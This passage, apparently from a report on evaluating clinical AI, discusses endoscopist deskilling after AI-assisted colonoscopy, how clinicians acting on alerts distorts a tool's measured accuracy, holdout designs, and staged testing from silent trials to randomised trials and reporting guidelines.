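In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

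In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The AI marked possible growths on the screen. It switched on or off automatically by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with unaided ones from the three months after, leaving out each clinic's first 100 procedures after the introduction.

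The detection rate in unaided colonoscopies fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate fell at all four clinics. At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years' experience on average.

The clinical harm is less clear. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, and they found cancer in eight patients, compared with six earlier. The growths they missed may have been mostly small, although cancers were too rare for a useful comparison.

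The study was observational, and the mix of patients changed along with the use of AI. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex made little difference (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). But the age adjustment only separated patients under 60 from those 60 or over, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks that other differences between the patients probably remained. The study also had no comparison clinics without AI, so it could not show whether detection rates were falling anyway over those months.

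The number of colonoscopies in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that busier doctors may have been tired or rushed. But the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than this, which weakens the objection. The study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, and Poland had suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. Those patients may differ from earlier ones in ways the records don't show. The study also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to show whether they were rushing.

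The clinics with the highest starting detection rates had the largest falls. At the top clinic, detection dropped by 12.1 points from 39.7%. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, because a clinic with an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three. That could explain why the best clinics fell furthest, but not, by itself, why the average across all four fell.

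Osmani also doubts that a doctor with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. A change of habit seems more likely. Doctors used to seeing markers on the screen may have searched less actively on days without them, much as some mammogram readers appear to search less when the software marks nothing. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable explanation, which they call skill reallocation. When software reliably spots growths, doctors may give more attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is off or wrong, for instance through regular practice without it.

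The Polish study didn't measure those other parts of the job, so it can't distinguish reallocation from inattention. In a reply to the letter, its researchers describe their work as "hypothesis-generating". That is fair for a before-and-after comparison in four clinics, though the result is worrying enough to need a proper test.

### Later studies of colonoscopy

The closest thing to a replication so far found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The study measured the share of 5,013 colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth of any type) at least 5 mm across.

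| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI. Their detection rate also looks higher after the AI was removed than before it was introduced, but the patients had changed, and adjusting for this almost eliminated the difference. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower limit corresponds to a fall in the detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%, so the study can't rule out a substantial loss. The Polish study's interval is 0.53 to 0.89, so both studies are compatible with a fall in the odds of 11% to 24%.

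The Polish and Norwegian studies may also have measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If the problem is a habit of waiting for the AI's markers, it could fade once the markers are gone, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing measurable from the AI, so perhaps they never relied on it much. A study that counts only polyps of 5 mm or more would also miss a decline in finding smaller ones.

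The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a longer study by Okumura and colleagues, with three years of data from a single centre and more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better. But doctors can improve over three years for many reasons, and that improvement could hide a loss of skill caused by the AI. The research team also included developers of the software.

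A letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group examined without AI. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors from dangerous growths by drawing their attention to trivial ones. The patients were matched but not randomised, so those examined without AI may have been at higher risk to begin with. Either way, a stable adenoma detection rate doesn't prove that doctors are still finding the most dangerous growths.

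### Why a short trial cannot detect a loss of skill

Qazi and colleagues could detect errors of commission in 75 minutes because wrong advice misleads people immediately. Deskilling takes weeks or years of use and appears when people work without the tool. Researchers can't observe it in a trial that ends after one session or tests the AI group only with the AI switched on.

A longer trial can miss it too if the same doctors work in both groups. Let B be their unaided detection rate before the tool arrived, U their unaided rate once they use the tool on other days, and A their rate with the tool. The trial reports A − U, but the change since before the tool is

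A − B = (A − U) − (B − U)

The last term is the loss of unaided performance. In Poland, the detection rate was 28.4% before the clinics had any AI (B). After they introduced it, the rate was 22.4% in colonoscopies without AI (U) and 25.3% in those with it (A). Comparing only the two later rates would suggest that AI raised detection by 2.9 points, although detection with AI was 3.1 points lower than before the clinics had it. Either difference could be due to chance, but the example shows how deskilling can make a tool look better by lowering the unaided performance it is compared with.

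Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this loss of skill may have inflated the benefits reported in earlier trials. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without. A loss of six percentage points in every control group would account for three-quarters of that gap. But as Zhou notes, we would need to know whether the doctors in each control group had been using AI, and those who hadn't could not have lost skill to it.

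Loss of skill also affects measurements of u0, the share of errors that people caught before the tool existed. If a hospital first measures u0 after a year with the tool, people may already have become worse at checking, and the tool would then be compared with a baseline that is too low.

A better trial would randomly assign doctors, rather than patients or dates, to work with or without AI for many months, and would test all of them without AI at the start and at intervals afterwards. Budzyń and colleagues recommend randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI, in random order. Crossover trials need fewer doctors, but a lasting loss of skill from using AI would carry over into a later period without it and distort the comparison.

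Such a trial would also have to be large. It would need roughly 820 unaided colonoscopies in each group at the final test to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, and about 3,400 in each group for a fall half that size. Both numbers would have to be higher in practice because results from the same doctor tend to be similar.

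## How acting on alerts distorts the tool's measured accuracy

When people act on an alert, they can change the outcome that evaluators later use to score it. Suppose a tool warns that a patient is about to deteriorate, staff treat her, and she stays well. The records then show an alert with no deterioration after it, which looks like a false alarm even if she stayed well because of the treatment.

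In a hypothetical example, a tool flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would have a bad outcome with usual care. Staff respond to the flags with an effective treatment, and only 15 of the flagged patients have a bad outcome. The tool's measured positive predictive value falls from 60% to 15% because the treatment prevented the other 45 bad outcomes.

A second hypothetical tool predicts which patients will die. It also flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and with usual care 40 of these and 40 of the other 900 would die. Doctors take a flag to mean that treatment is hopeless, so they do less for the flagged patients, and 70 of them die. The tool's positive predictive value rises from 40% to 70% because the doctors' response to its flags caused 30 more deaths.

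| | First tool, usual care | First tool, staff act on flags | Second tool, usual care | Second tool, doctors act on flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outcomes among 1,000 patients | 100 | 55 | 80 | 110 |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 15% | 40% | 70% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 27% | 50% | 64% |
| Specificity | 96% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Share of unflagged patients with no bad outcome | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% |

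A hospital that looked only at accuracy would keep the second tool and withdraw the first. The last row doesn't change because staff treated the unflagged patients as before. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) prove in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that this holds whenever a tool affects decisions only through its flags. It would not hold if staff also became less careful with unflagged patients.

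Tools that predict future events are more exposed to this problem than tools that detect existing disease, because treatment can prevent the predicted event. If a radiologist recalls a woman because a tool marked her mammogram, the recall doesn't make her cancer disappear, so the mark still counts as correct. Staff decisions can also distort the score when they are used as the right answers. The anticoagulant tool, for example, learned from pharmacists' interventions. If its developers retrained it on orders from after its introduction, the data would include interventions that pharmacists made only because of a flag, and those flags would count as correct even if the orders had been sound.

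The distortion also depends on how much the tool changes outcomes. In the kidney alert trial, patients did about equally well overall whether their alerts were visible or silent, so measuring the tool's accuracy from those outcomes would have given a roughly correct result.

### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes the general problem. It calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank predicts that a customer may default on a loan and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that the term covers both self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions.

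In their notation, θ stands for the model's settings, and D(θ) for the data that result when people act on that model's predictions. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures the model's error on a case Z. The performative risk is the average error on the data that the model itself helps to produce:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

An offline test averages the same error over stored cases, whose outcomes this model did not influence. A silent trial averages it over live cases, but the model doesn't influence those outcomes either, because nobody sees its flags. In silent trials, the two hypothetical tools would have positive predictive values of 60% and 40%. Both figures would be correct, but nobody could tell from them that the first tool, once in use, would prevent 45 bad outcomes and the second would cause 30 deaths.

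A low performative risk doesn't mean that patients do well. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it, and doctors who treat more intensively when the predicted risk is higher. A prediction of 30% could lead to mild treatment, which would bring the real risk to 30%. The prediction would be right, and retraining the model on the results would leave it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. But the patient would have been better off with a prediction of 50%, because the doctors would have treated her more intensively.

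### When a higher AUROC means harm

The second invented tool is an extreme case, but *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can do harm and keep a good AUROC under ordinary conditions. In the paper's hypothetical example, a hospital wants to spare some patients with end-stage cancer the side effects of radiotherapy. It predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only the patients with slow-growing tumours, who tend to live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would benefit most.

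Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 with fast-growing ones survive six months. After the change, only 20 of those with fast-growing tumours survive. Twenty more patients die, but the AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart.

The general result depends on strict assumptions. The model uses a single yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow growth. Doctors used to treat everyone or no one, and now treat only one of the two groups. The mix of patients stays the same. Because only one group's treatment has changed, a rise in AUROC means that this group's outcomes have moved further from the other group's. That can be good or bad, depending on which group's treatment changed.

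| Treatment before the model | Treatment with the model | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| everyone | only patients with a good prognosis | harm | benefit |
| no one | only patients with a good prognosis | benefit | harm |
| everyone | only high-risk patients | benefit | harm |
| no one | only high-risk patients | harm | benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row. A typical alert is closest to the last row, since staff give high-risk patients treatment they would not otherwise have had. If the treatment works, AUROC should fall.

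Calibration has a similar problem. A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match the actual risks, so that, for instance, 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if their model stays calibrated after doctors start using it, then either doctors haven't changed anyone's treatment or the changes made no difference to the outcome. They call such a model useless for treatment decisions. That seems too strong, because a model that let doctors stop an ineffective treatment with bad side effects would stay calibrated and still help patients.

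A hospital can't use the table to work out the effect of its sepsis alert, because real hospitals seldom treat everyone or no one, and most tools use many features. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend this method only for looking back at models that hospitals introduced without proper testing. AUROC can also fall because the patients have changed or the software has a fault, so developers could too easily attribute every poor score to their tool's success.

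According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, US and European regulators' guidance on monitoring AI in use focuses on predictive performance. A hospital that follows this guidance could miss a harmful tool or withdraw a useful one unless it also tracks treatment decisions and patient outcomes.

### Retraining on altered outcomes

Developers often respond to falling accuracy by retraining the model on recent data, which can make this problem worse. In the first invented example, only 15% of patients like those flagged would have a bad outcome in the new data. If the tool's threshold for flagging is a predicted risk of 30%, the retrained version would no longer flag these patients. Staff would stop giving them the extra treatment, and their rate of bad outcomes would return to 60%. The next retraining would restore the flags and restart the cycle.

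Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges under certain conditions, including that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. A treatment cut-off can break that condition, because a slight change in a patient's score can decide whether she gets treatment.

Retraining can also entrench a self-fulfilling prediction. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that guides the use of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood when the lungs fail. The hospital doesn't offer ECMO to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. The model gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. After retraining on these deaths, the model puts their chance at 0%. Even if ECMO improved enough to save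 some of these patients, the data would never show it, because none of them would receive it.

University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a 2023 simulation by Akhil Vaid and colleagues, based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission, and the researchers simulated the effect of doctors acting on the predictions. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results for three scenarios:

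- A model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining.
- A new model for death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when the hospital had already been using a model for kidney injury. Preventing kidney injury can also prevent deaths, so the first model had altered the second one's data.
- Two models in use at the same time each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

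These simulated figures show what could happen, not how much accuracy real hospitals are losing. They depend on assumptions about how often doctors respond to alerts and how well treatment works. The effect would probably be much smaller at a hospital where staff ignore most alerts.

### Evidence from real use

Direct evidence is scarce, partly because few hospitals publish the necessary data. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, a systematic review, found that most studies of sepsis models in use did not report the models' live accuracy. Of the three that did, two reported marked declines and one reported an improvement. Successful treatment could have caused the declines, but so could any of the differences between stored and live cases.

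Scotland's health service has had to plan for this problem with SPARRA, a score that predicts each resident's risk of an emergency hospital admission. Family doctors have been able to see the third version since about 2012. In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) built the fourth version from the records of 4.8 million people between 2013 and 2018. If doctors had used the old scores to prevent admissions, the new model would underestimate the risk for similar patients. Liley and colleagues suggest showing doctors the higher of the two scores, which slightly reduces accuracy but avoids that danger. They did not measure how much the old scores had altered the data.

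The best real evidence on self-fulfilling predictions concerns doctors' own forecasts. Many patients in a coma after a cardiac arrest die because doctors expect a poor outcome and withdraw life support. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked 38 experts to review 1,431 patients at one US centre who had died after such a decision, or from organ failure or another arrest. In 913 cases (64%), at least one expert thought that, with continued treatment, the patient would have had at least a 1% chance of waking and leaving hospital. In only 227 cases (16%) did all the experts who reviewed the case think so.

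Some of these patients might have survived, but probably not many, since the experts' median estimate was below 1%. The experts knew the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. A model trained on these records would still be trained as if no patient who died could have recovered.

Patients whose doctors don't withdraw life support early provide better evidence on whether predictions of a poor outcome are self-fulfilling. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 people in Germany who were still comatose after three days and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. Nobody with two or more unfavourable test results within 14 days had a good outcome a year later. This suggests that self-fulfilling prophecies are not the main reason such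 tests look accurate. But only 33 patients recovered well. Even if all of them had a full set of tests, a method that wrongly predicted a poor outcome for one recoverable patient in ten could have made no errors by luck.

### Recording who saw which flag

Vaid recommends that hospitals track which patients' care was affected by a prediction. That requires recording whether the tool flagged the patient, who saw the flag and what they did next. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that such records help explain a fall in accuracy. If staff acted on most flags, the fall may be a sign of success.

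A record can't show what would have happened without the flag, and scoring the tool only on flagged patients whom staff left untreated would be a mistake. Suppose that in the first invented example, staff treat 80 of the 100 flagged patients, including 55 of the 60 who would otherwise have had a bad outcome, and leave the other 20 untreated because they look less ill. Five of those 20 have a bad outcome, so the positive predictive value appears to be 25% when it is really 60%.

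Ansari and colleagues propose a statistical correction that adds back the bad outcomes that treatment prevented. In the example, treatment prevented 45 bad outcomes among the 100 flagged patients, so adding 45 points to the observed 15% gives the correct 60%. The correction worked well in simulations, but a hospital would have to estimate the 45 from its records. An estimate of 30 would produce a corrected figure of only 45%. A good estimate requires data on everything that influences both doctors' decisions and patients' outcomes, which hospitals rarely have. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, so it wouldn't suit a sepsis model that produces a new score every 15 minutes.

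Heavy reliance on a tool makes monitoring harder still. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) used simulations to examine how too much trust in a model can delay the discovery that it has got worse. If staff treat every flagged patient, there are no untreated flagged patients whose outcomes would show which flags were wrong.

### Randomised withholding

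Randomised withholding means hiding the flags for a random share of patients, much as Penda did when it ran its tool in shadow mode for half its clinicians. In the first invented example, 60% of the flagged patients whose flags were hidden would have a bad outcome, compared with 15% of those whose flags staff saw. The 60% is the tool's actual positive predictive value, and the difference between the two figures measures the benefit of showing the flags. Developers can also retrain the model on the patients whose flags were hidden, because the tool has not altered their outcomes.

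The main cost falls on those patients. Each 100 hidden flags in the example would lead to 45 avoidable bad outcomes. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, give a formula for the number of patients needed to detect that predictions affect outcomes. If the rates of bad outcomes are a and b, each group needs at least

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

N is nine for rates of 60% and 15%, and about 12,000 for rates of 20% and 19%. A study of size N would detect the effect only about half the time, so a reliable one would need roughly twice as many flags. Hiding nine flags in the first case would lead to about four more bad outcomes, while hiding 12,000 in the second would lead to about 120. Confirming a small benefit therefore leads to more bad outcomes than confirming a large one, although nobody would know beforehand whether the flags were helping at all.

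When the group is used for retraining, its size is a compromise. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues use the example of a score that helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition with high blood pressure. If too few women go without the score, the retrained model will be inaccurate for everyone, but if too many do, more of them will miss useful treatment. Under simplifying assumptions, the total harm from both problems with a well-chosen group grows in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is now the whole population. With 1,000 times as many patients, the total harm would be only about 100 times as great.

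*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to choose which patients go without the score. Choosing individuals at random without their consent gives the most representative group. Asking for volunteers gives patients a choice, but those who volunteer may differ from other patients. Choosing whole hospitals or areas at random lets doctors treat all their own patients alike, but makes care depend on where people live. The paper favours random selection on statistical grounds, but says no method may be justifiable if going without the score could seriously harm someone.

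Hiding a patient's flags can also mislead doctors who don't know the flags are hidden. They may take the blank screen as reassurance and check less carefully than they did before the tool existed. The comparison would then exaggerate the tool's benefit over having no tool. Telling doctors that the flags are hidden avoids this false reassurance, but they may take extra care with those patients, which would make the tool look less useful.

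### Judging the tool by outcomes

A hospital can instead ask whether patients do better with the tool, regardless of how its accuracy has changed. In the invented examples, the first tool cuts bad outcomes from 100 to 55 per 1,000 patients, and the second raises deaths from 80 to 110.

Comparing outcomes before and after a tool's introduction is easy but unreliable. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* describes a study by Winslow and colleagues of a tool that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate. The tool ran for ten months without showing staff its alerts. After a two-month introduction, staff saw the alerts for ten months. Deaths fell significantly among patients above the alert threshold, but they also fell among patients below it, whom the alerts should not have affected. Staff training or the attention that came with the project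 may have helped both groups.

Outcomes also don't show whether a tool failed because of its predictions, the staff's response or the treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues think the best test is a trial that gives the tool to randomly chosen clinicians and compares their patients with those of clinicians who don't have it. Such a trial can take years, and Balcarcel and colleagues warn that the model may be out of date by the time the results arrive.

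## Testing in stages, from stored records to randomised trials

In staged evaluation, a tool reaches more patients and staff only after it has passed a cheaper or safer test. Early tests can reveal basic problems, such as a tool being unable to read a hospital's image files, before an expensive randomised trial begins. Drug companies have long tested in stages, running small safety studies before the large trials that show whether a drug works.

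Researchers have not agreed on one sequence of stages for testing AI. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies* (2026) found 46 frameworks for evaluating clinical AI or reporting the results, and their requirements differ widely. The sequence below has five stages.

| Stage | Question | People exposed | What it measures | Reasons to stop | Failures it cannot reveal |
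|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored data | Can the tool tell bad cases from sound ones? | None | Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC, overall and by patient group | Poor accuracy, or much worse accuracy for some patients | Late or missing live data; anything staff do with the flags |
| Silent trial | Does it work on live cases at this hospital? | Patients whose data it reads, with no change to their care | Accuracy on live cases, delays, number of flags, errors that staff miss unaided | A large fall in accuracy; more flags than staff could handle | Ignored flags, wrong advice that staff accept, less careful checking |
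| Small live study | Can staff use it safely? | A few staff and their patients | Use, responses to flags, changes to routine, malfunctions | Harm to patients; staff who can't or won't use it | Small effects on outcomes, rare harms, slow loss of skill |
| Randomised trial | Do patients do better with it? | Hundreds to many thousands of patients | Outcomes with and without the tool | Harm, or too little benefit to justify the cost | Later changes in software, staff or patients |
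| Monitoring after release | Does it still help? | Everyone at the hospitals that use it | Faults, flags, responses and outcomes | Harm, or a decline that nobody can explain | What would have happened without the tool, unless the hospital hides some flags at random |

Early stages also make later results easier to interpret. If a trial finds no benefit and nobody has run a silent trial, researchers may not know whether the tool was inaccurate or staff ignored good advice. But passing one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. AI Consult went through almost all the stages, and its randomised trial still found no clear benefit.

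A team should write down what results would make it stop before it sees any, because people who have spent two years on a tool can usually find a reason to continue. A hospital might decide, for example, that a sepsis tool can go live only if it raises no more than ten flags per ward per day and at least one in five flags is correct.

### Silent trials

The Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI) is an international project writing guidance for silent trials. McCradden and colleagues, who introduced the project, want these trials to cover more than accuracy. A hospital can also use a silent trial to choose the cut-off for a flag, check data security, compare results between local groups of patients and ask patients what they think of the tool.

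Few published trials seem to be this broad. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, part of the CANAIRI project, identified 891 articles from 2015 to 2025 and included 75. Nearly all the papers reported measures such as AUROC, sensitivity and positive predictive value. Far fewer checked the tool's output against what clinicians found in the same patients, and those checks varied greatly in thoroughness. The papers also included relatively little about how staff would interact with the tool. Lana Tikhomirov, who co-wrote the review, says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that some trials concentrated on measures with no clinical use.

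The shortage of evidence on human interaction is partly unavoidable, since staff can't respond to flags they don't see. The lack of checking is more worrying, because if researchers assume the hospital's records are correct, the silent trial will repeat a flaw in the anticoagulant tool's training data, which left out errors that staff had missed.

*How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment* (Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues, 2022) describes a plan for a more thorough trial. The model to be tested estimates the risk that a child in intensive care will deteriorate. Hospitals don't record deterioration as a single event, so the developers trained the model on cardiac arrests, which are only one form of it. For six months, medical trainees would judge the risk at patients' bedsides. They would see the model's estimate only after entering their own judgement, which they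 could then revise. With about 200 admissions a month, they could assess up to 1,200 children.

This design provides fresh answers for scoring the model and shows how far the model's estimate sways a clinician. The trainees would not be responsible for patients' care while taking part, so their judgements would not affect treatment. That also limits the result, because a trainee with one task may consider the estimate more carefully than a nurse caring for six patients.

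The plan also includes a log of system failures and a check on whether the software can process data fast enough. However, a silent trial can't measure savings in staff time. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that, for software that reads tissue samples, hidden results can suggest how the work might change but can't show that pathologists would finish sooner.

The length of a silent trial should depend on how many errors it is likely to contain. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, researchers need roughly 140 errors. If 2% of cases contain an error, as in the invented example of 10,000 cases, they need about 7,000 cases. If only 0.2% do, they need about 70,000. A hospital that runs every silent trial for three months will learn much less about rare errors than about common ones.

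### Small live studies and DECIDE-AI

The next stage lets a small number of staff see the flags and act on them. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, set out what researchers should report from such a study. Their guideline, DECIDE-AI, draws on the views of 151 experts from 18 countries. It has 27 items, of which ten would suit most clinical studies, such as stating the objectives and the main results. The other 17 are specific to AI and cover these topics, among others:

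| Topic | What researchers should report |
|---|---|
| Users | How they recruited the users, how they chose the number, and users' characteristics |
| Training | How users became familiar with the tool before the study |
| Software | The version, its inputs, how it handles missing data, how users see its output, and any changes during the study |
| Workflow | When staff use the tool, who makes the final decision and how, and what changes in the care routine |
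| Use and agreement | How often staff used the tool, when and why they departed from its advice, and whether it changed their minds |
| Human factors | How usable the tool is, and how users' performance changes with experience |
| Safety | How researchers looked for errors and risks to patients, how often errors occurred, their apparent causes, and whether anyone could correct them |

The experts debated whether to treat the clinicians in a study as participants or just as operators of the software. They chose participants, because a tool may work well for experienced users and badly for others. A study with four enthusiastic consultants would be weak evidence of how a junior doctor on a night shift would use the same tool.

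A comparison group is optional at this stage. If treatment failures were as rare as in the AI Consult trial, two groups of 200 patients would have only about four failures each, far too few to reveal a difference. Under DECIDE-AI, developers may also change the tool during the study if they do so safely and report the changes. They can then keep one version unchanged for the randomised trial. This stage is meant for finding and correcting problems like the slow responses and badly timed alerts that Penda had early on.

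The guideline leaves out users' trust in the tool because the experts knew of no accepted way to measure it. This seems sensible, because in the experiment with meaningless drug-sensitivity labels, physicians who rated the AI as less reliable did not follow its labels significantly less.

A bigger weakness is that DECIDE-AI covers how far users agreed with the tool, but does not explicitly call for separate figures for right and wrong advice. Agreement of 80% could mean that users accepted every correct recommendation and rejected every wrong one, or that they accepted advice without reading it. To show whether people and software work well together, researchers would need to report agreement with right and wrong advice separately, and how often users caught errors that the tool missed.

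*Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* describes an early live study in Kenya. Health workers had two days of training and had to score at least 80% on a test before using the tool. Trained colleagues then coached new staff. The researchers measured how many people adopted the tool, whether its advice matched national guidelines, and how long staff took to reach a decision. These measures are useful before a trial, but they don't show whether more babies recovered.

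Many published studies omit much of the information listed in the DECIDE-AI reporting guideline. Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, scored 19 studies of AI tools for detecting glaucoma, a common eye disease. On average, the studies reported 85% of the generic items but only 30% of the AI-specific ones. Judging them by this guideline is somewhat unfair, because at least nine predated it. The reviewers also counted any study with patients' informed consent as an early clinical evaluation, so some may have had no clinical users to describe.

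*Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* found a similar gap in a smaller set of studies. The studies reported a median of 3.5 of the 17 AI-specific items. None reported whether the tool, its hardware or its users had made any errors, so readers can't tell whether no errors occurred or nobody checked for them.

Full compliance with DECIDE-AI would not make a study good, because DECIDE-AI doesn't set out how to run one. For example, researchers can satisfy the item on learning curves by stating that they did not measure them and explaining why. Such reporting still helps readers see what a study left out.

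### Reporting guidelines for randomised trials

Two further guidelines cover randomised trials. SPIRIT-AI applies to the protocol written before the trial, and CONSORT-AI to the report published afterwards. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, a SPIRIT-AI protocol describes the planned system, the workflow around it, and how staff will handle its inputs and outputs. A CONSORT-AI report should cover the skills that users needed and analyse the cases in which the tool made errors.

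None of these guidelines is a legal requirement. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* describes AI reporting standards in general as voluntary. A journal can refuse a paper that ignores them, but the refusal does not stop a company from selling the tool described in the paper.

*Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* checked trial reports against CONSORT-AI. Only 36.5% fully reported an analysis of errors, and 33.8% fully reported human–AI interaction. According to *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, the human–AI interaction item covers how people handle the data that go into the AI, such as choosing which part of a tissue slide it examines. About half of the reports fully covered a separate item on how the AI's output contributed to clinical decisions.

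### How many tools go through the stages

*Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) covers 86 trials published between 2018 and late 2023. The main result was favourable in 70 of them (81%). Of these, 65 showed a significant improvement, and five showed that the AI was not worse than the alternative by more than an agreed margin.

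This success rate is limited evidence about patients' health, because the main measure in 46 of the trials was diagnostic yield or performance, such as how many growths doctors found in a colonoscopy. Such a trial can succeed even if no patient lives longer. Most trials (63%) took place at a single centre, and the median trial included 359 patients. Thirty-seven were in gastroenterology, and four research groups or companies had run 24 of those, so the 81% depends heavily on similar tools doing similar jobs. Of the 52 trials that measured how long staff took, 18 found that AI made the work significantly faster and 13 found that it made the work slower.

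Most tools on the market have had no such trial. A University of North Carolina study examined 521 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised from 2016 to 2022. *43% of AI Health Tools Fall Short on Public Data* (2024) reports that 43% had no public evidence of testing on real patient data. According to MedTech Dive, 144 of the 292 devices with such evidence had been tested in retrospective studies. In a later count of 903 devices listed up to August 2024, about 56% had a clinical performance study (RAPS, 2025).

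The earlier studies count a test on stored scans as clinical evidence. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for registered trials in their census of 1,357 devices and linked only 2.5% to one, so their result doesn't conflict with the figures above. Many devices have passed the first stage and have no public record of a later one. In radiology, which has more AI devices than all other fields combined, Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials for three of 1,059 devices.

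Orthopaedic tools show a similar pattern. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 69% of device applications reported a retrospective analysis, 9% a formal trial and 23% no clinical testing.

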